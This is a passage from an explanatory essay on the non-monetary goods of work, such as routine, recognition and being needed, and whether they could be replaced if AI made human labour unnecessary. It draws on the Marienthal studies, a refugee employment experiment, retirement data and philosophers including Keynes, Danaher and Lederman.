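Governments have rarely redistributed on this scale by peaceful agreement. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that the largest falls in inequality followed mass warfare, revolution, the collapse of states or deadly epidemics. AI could be different if it made owners so rich that sharing cost them little, but they would still have to be willing to share or be forced to.

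Even a generous ownership stake would not replace everything workers lose. Someone with one of 300 million equal shares in a fund would get an income but could not stop production by staying home. They would depend on courts to enforce their rights and on elections to protect the courts. People who want shares and enforceable rights to them are therefore in a better position to demand them while employers and governments still need their work, as Hollywood writers were when they went on strike in 2023.

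## What does work give people besides pay, and can it be replaced?

Work gives people a routine, company, status, a way to get good at something, and the knowledge that others need what they do. People who lose their jobs tend to become less happy, and the lost income explains only part of the drop. But nearly all the evidence comes from societies that expect adults to work, and some of the harm comes from failing to meet that expectation, so the evidence may exaggerate how bad people would feel if nobody needed a job. Being needed looks like the hardest of these to replace, because obsoleting AI could also do much of the useful work that people now do unpaid.

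### What jobs supply

The best-known list of what work provides besides pay comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who thought a job met five needs whether or not people liked it. It structures their time, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society, and keeps them active. Employers mostly provide these as a side effect of needing people to turn up at the same place and do something together.

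The philosophy paper *The goods of work (other than money!)*, by Gheaus and Herzog, lists four goods: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. The list overlaps with Jahoda's but leaves out the timetable and adds excellence. A job can supply some of these goods without the others. A gravedigger does something society needs, but may have no colleagues, little prestige and no sense of getting better at anything. Some bankers before the 2008 crash had skill, colleagues and prestige but contributed little to society or harmed it.

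Money can't buy any of the four goods. Gheaus and Herzog think these goods are tied to jobs mainly because jobs take up so much time. Someone who works full time and looks after children has few hours left to learn the cello or run a club. If people worked much less, or had a basic income, it would matter less whether their jobs supplied these goods, because they could look for them elsewhere.

*Good Work* objects to treating contribution as just one of the goods that work offers. It argues that most people will want the other goods, such as developing their abilities, only if they want part of their life to be about the good of others. If this is right, learning the cello is a poor substitute for being a nurse, however well it goes.

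People can lose their jobs and still have work to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor* warns against treating work and employment as the same thing, because some claims are true of only one. Nursing a sick parent, for example, is work but is usually unpaid. Employment also has drawbacks that unpaid work may not, such as a bullying boss or a shift that ends after the children are asleep.

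### Marienthal in 1933 and 2021

Jahoda's list grew out of a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed in the Great Depression. About three quarters of its families had nobody in work. Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel reported in 1933 that the villagers had more free time than ever and did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly down the main street and stopped often, while women, who still had the housework, kept moving. But the women missed the factory too, and one said she longed to go back, "not only for the money".

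The villagers were also very poor. Their unemployment benefits were a fraction of their old wages and eventually ran out, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing pay.

Ninety years later, the regional employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the programme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar people and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. Some participants went to ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens or helped elderly residents. Participation was voluntary, and nobody turned down a job offer.

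In February 2021 the first group had been eligible for jobs for about two months and the second was still waiting. Both groups answered questions based on Jahoda's list, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better:

| | First group | Waiting group |
|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Company | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 |
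| Structured time | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Freedom from money worries | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The first group did better on every item, but only about 20 people in each group answered. The differences in recognition and money worries are unlikely to be due to chance, the difference in activity is borderline, and the other three could easily be due to chance. Overall well-being was higher in the first group, at 0.73 against 0.58, though symptoms of depression and anxiety were about the same in both groups.

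The jobs paid more than unemployment benefits, so some of the extra well-being probably came from the money. Average income was €1,280 a month in the first group and €888 in the second. Kasy and Lehner later compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns and found that the gains had mostly lasted. That comparison is weaker because only about a third of the people they approached in those towns replied.

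### The same money with and without work

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated work from pay by giving some people a job and others the same amount of money without work. The 745 participants were Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, where they could not legally hold formal jobs. Only 11 percent had worked in the previous month.

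The researchers assigned whole neighbourhoods at random. In some, participants got a part-time job for eight weeks that paid an average of 450 taka, or about $5.30, a week. They walked around four times each working day and recorded on picture sheets what their neighbours were doing, supposedly to help charities plan services. In other neighbourhoods, participants got 450 taka a week just for answering a five-minute survey. A third group got 50 taka for the same survey.

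The job raised an index of well-being by 0.21 units compared with the third group, while the cash raised it by 0.06, which is not distinguishable from zero. The job's effect on depression was almost as large as the difference between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. People with the job also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which makes it less likely that they reported feeling better only to please the researchers.

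After the eight weeks, about 70 percent of the workers were willing to work one more week without pay (the paper's abstract gives 66 percent). The researchers then offered these volunteers 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had saved, to answer a short survey instead. About 55 percent of all the workers still preferred the unpaid job.

Jahoda's list does not explain these results very well. Without the job, the refugees spoke to an average of 14 adults a day, and the job added little social contact. Getting a calendar of working days in advance, rather than learning the schedule week by week, made no difference to workers' well-being. People who had spent more of their day idle before the study did not benefit more than others.

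The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families. Compared with men who got neither the job nor the cash, men with the job rated themselves higher and men who got the cash rated themselves slightly lower. Women felt more valued with either the job or the cash. Hussam and colleagues point out that men in this community are traditionally the breadwinners and may have experienced the cash as a handout. This explanation is tentative because, apart from the calendar, they did not vary these features of the job separately.

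The job was also unusually pleasant. It took about two and a half hours a day, the employer was lenient, and the participants had few other ways to spend their time. Eight weeks of such work is weak evidence of how someone would feel after 20 years in a call centre.

An American trial gave people money without taking away their jobs. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman helped fund, paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two fewer hours a week than the others and spent more time on leisure. They were also less stressed in the first year, but not after that.

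So even a substantial payment did not make people happier for long, and few gave up work. But they knew the money would stop after three years, and $1,000 a month is hard to live on in the United States. Most of them still needed a job, so we can learn little from the trial about people who could live comfortably without one.

### Retiring from unemployment

People who worry about a world without work often reason as follows:

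1. Unemployed people are unhappy, and lost income explains only part of it.
2. Obsoleting AI would leave most people without jobs.
3. Therefore most people would be unhappy, even if they had enough money.

This assumes that being out of work would hurt as much if everyone else were out of work too. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) tested this in *Changing Identity* by looking at long-term unemployed people who retire. When they retire, they still have no job, and their free time and income stay about the same, but people no longer expect them to work.

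The researchers used a German survey in which the same people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 every year. It included 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment and about 2,100 who retired from jobs. All of them said they did not intend to work again.

| | Year before retiring | First year of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.1 | 6.5 |

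In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers compare the gain with that from getting married, which raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points on average. They attribute the gain to identity. People of working age judge themselves by whether they have a job, while pensioners don't, so retiring lets unemployed people stop seeing themselves as failing, without changing much else in their lives.

Earlier studies that Hetschko and colleagues cite also suggest that other people's expectations matter. In Britain, the gap in well-being between unemployed and employed people is smaller where local unemployment is high. Another study used votes on cutting unemployment benefits to measure how strongly people in each area believed in work, and found that unemployment hurt more where that belief was stronger. Different kinds of people may be out of work in different places, which is a weakness in these comparisons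 that the retirement study avoids.

However, retirement changes more than expectations. A pension is safer than unemployment benefits, and pensioners don't have to look for work. After the study accounted for whether people had been job-hunting, unemployed men who retired still gained 0.41 points compared with similar men who retired from jobs. Pressure from the employment office can't fully explain the gain either, because for most of the period Germans aged 58 or over could claim benefits without accepting job offers. The study did not measure how much people valued the security of a pension.

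### If nobody had to work

The retirement study weakens the argument for mass unhappiness, but it is unclear by how much. In the raw figures, retirement narrows the gap between the two groups by only about a third, from 1.05 points to 0.69. Some of the remaining gap probably has nothing to do with unemployment, since the people who had been unemployed also had lower incomes, worse health and less education. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers concluded that retirement returned people to the level of satisfaction they had before losing their jobs. If so, expectations could account for most of the lasting harm.

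The results for women fit this pattern less well. Women who had not been unemployed earlier in life gained almost nothing from retiring. In the refugee experiment, too, men seemed to benefit more than women from having work instead of cash. Both results could mean that much of the harm comes from the expectation that men provide for their families. That expectation might fade if every household lived on a dividend from AI.

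But the refugees also give a reason for doubt. Hardly anyone in the camps had a job, so being out of work was normal there, yet work still made people feel better. Most families in Marienthal were also out of work, and this did not prevent despair, although poverty could explain that. People may keep the expectation of working from their earlier lives. The Rohingya had been in the camps for only about two years when the experiment began.

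Pensioners may also be content because they can look back on decades of work, and many have a house, a marriage and friends from those years. A 25-year-old who had never been needed at work would have none of that to look back on. No study has followed young people with good incomes in a society where nobody works, because no such society exists.

The period before everyone stops working might be harder than the period after. If AI replaced accountants ten years before it replaced plumbers, the accountants would be out of work while their neighbours still thought a respectable adult should have a job. They would also lose their pay, and displaced workers' earnings can take many years to recover, if they recover at all.

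### Keynes and Danaher

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought people could learn to live without much work, but with difficulty. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. People's permanent problem would then be how to use their leisure "to live wisely and agreeably and well". Keynes dreaded the adjustment, because people had learned over countless generations to strive and not to enjoy. He thought most of the rich, who already didn't need to work, had used their freedom badly.

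Keynes suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a 15-hour week. Living standards have risen about as much as he predicted, but full-time workers in rich countries still usually work more than twice those hours, probably partly because they kept finding new things to buy, as Trammell argues about machine-made goods. Their long hours don't prove that more leisure would make them miserable, since employers may not offer 15-hour jobs and few people could pay today's rents on the wages from one.

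Keynes thought the main thing people would lose was the habit of work. Habits can change over a few generations, particularly if schools stop preparing children mainly for jobs. People might not have that long to adjust to obsoleting AI, and it would not leave enough necessary mental work to share out in the 15-hour week Keynes imagined.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that we should hurry to make humans obsolete in it. Danaher's reasons are that employers control what people do, jobs are often insecure, and work takes over people's free time. In an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Danaher explains that the antiwork argument applies to paid work, not to every human activity. A retired engineer who repairs old radios for fun is therefore not a counterexample.

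Danaher thinks that people who no longer worked would mainly lose pay, and that they could get an income some other way. That is optimistic, because a later government could easily cut such an income. Most of Danaher's complaints about work concern how employers organise it. Shorter hours, secure contracts and more say for staff would address many of them and still leave people with something useful to do. Danaher's argument is strongest for the many jobs that nobody would do without pay.

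### Being needed

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, takes the loss more seriously but reaches a similar conclusion. In his essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, he describes fits of dread at the thought that everyone might lose their job, then asks whether the dread is justified.

Lederman first argues that a discovery matters because of what it does for people. If aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse, because his discovery still saved people. If AI found every important theorem, no mathematician could be the first to prove one, but people would still get the benefits of AI's discoveries.

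Service is different. Lederman thinks meeting other people's needs is good in itself, so if machines met them all, the world would lose something valuable. But it would be odd to regret the end of disease because doctors had nobody left to cure. In Lederman's view, a world that no longer needed human work could be better overall and still give people reason to grieve.

Lederman compares the loss of work to the loss of an older way of life in a valley in the Italian Alps, where the local dialects are dying. Some of the dialects have separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts, from a time when people depended on chestnuts for food. Older people miss that way of life, but they don't want to go back to being unsure of their next meal. Lederman expects to feel much the same about work, and expects the next generation to manage better.

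This argument is persuasive that such a world could be good, but less persuasive about how many people would find it good. One reader objected that most people can't find meaning without goals that matter beyond a game. Lederman replied that professors probably find this harder than other people do, because they love their jobs so much. The evidence on retirement gives Lederman some support, but neither can settle the question by argument.

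Restrepo raises a similar worry at the end of the paper on wages after AGI. Work has given people recognition that their efforts made society better off, and the sense that they would be missed. They would lose that sense once half of them could stay home and output would barely fall.

Restrepo's point is about workers as a group. Even today, the economy would not miss a single bus driver, and the bus company could soon hire another. But somebody has to drive the bus, and the passengers depend on that person. If the bus could drive itself, they would no longer need a human driver. A person could still drive it, but only for that person's own benefit.

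People can also be missed for who they are. A widow misses her husband even if someone else can do his chores better. AI would threaten the importance people get from doing useful work, as the bus driver does, much more than the husband's kind. Restrepo allows that people might keep some meaningful jobs in hospitality and live performance, where customers may want a person, but only some workers could have those jobs.

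### Family, sport, art and civic life

Sport doesn't depend on anything being scarce. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A marathon runner could cover the distance by taxi, but that doesn't make the race pointless. Training gives people a timetable, exercise and a skill to improve. A team can also make people need each other, because a rowing crew of eight can't race with seven, and the rules don't allow a robot to replace the missing rower.

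AI may take more away from the best Go players than from most others, who were never going to be the best. Lee Sedol, a Go champion, lost to an AI in 2016 and later retired, explaining that even the top human player could no longer be the best.

Making art can give people many of the same benefits. Members of a choir, for example, meet every week, get better with practice and are missed when they are absent. A novelist who writes to be read has a harder problem, because readers may prefer novels written by AI. Research raises a similar problem. Lederman suggests that people might study mathematics to understand it rather than to find something new, but admits that this is little consolation to someone trained to make discoveries.

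Family life looks safest from AI, but AI might change it too. Lederman discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that robots could become better than parents at raising children. They would teach well and never lose their temper, so a loving parent might have to let them take over. Lederman replies that much of what family members do for each other is small, and that its value may lie in who does it. For example, a child might want her father to read her a story even if a robot could read it better. This reply is less convincing for serious needs, since few parents would insist on treating a child's illness themselves if a machine could do it better.

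The refugees also had family and religion. Many were married, and men spent about an hour and a half a day at prayer and three hours with friends, mostly at tea stalls. Yet the refugees felt more valuable to their families when they had a job. More time at home may not replace a job for people who believe that looking after a family means earning money for it.

Civic life might offer people a role that doesn't depend on being better than a machine. AI could work out the cheapest route for a new road, but it can't decide for the residents whether they would rather keep a wood that lies in the way. Town councils, juries and parents' committees need people because the decisions are theirs to make. But those decisions have to count, and serving on a committee would become just another hobby if governments no longer had to listen to people who don't work.

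All of these substitutes require people to choose them. A job makes people get up, meet others and finish things even when they don't feel like it, because they need the pay. Nobody in Marienthal had to go to the library, and the villagers stopped going when they had the most time to read.
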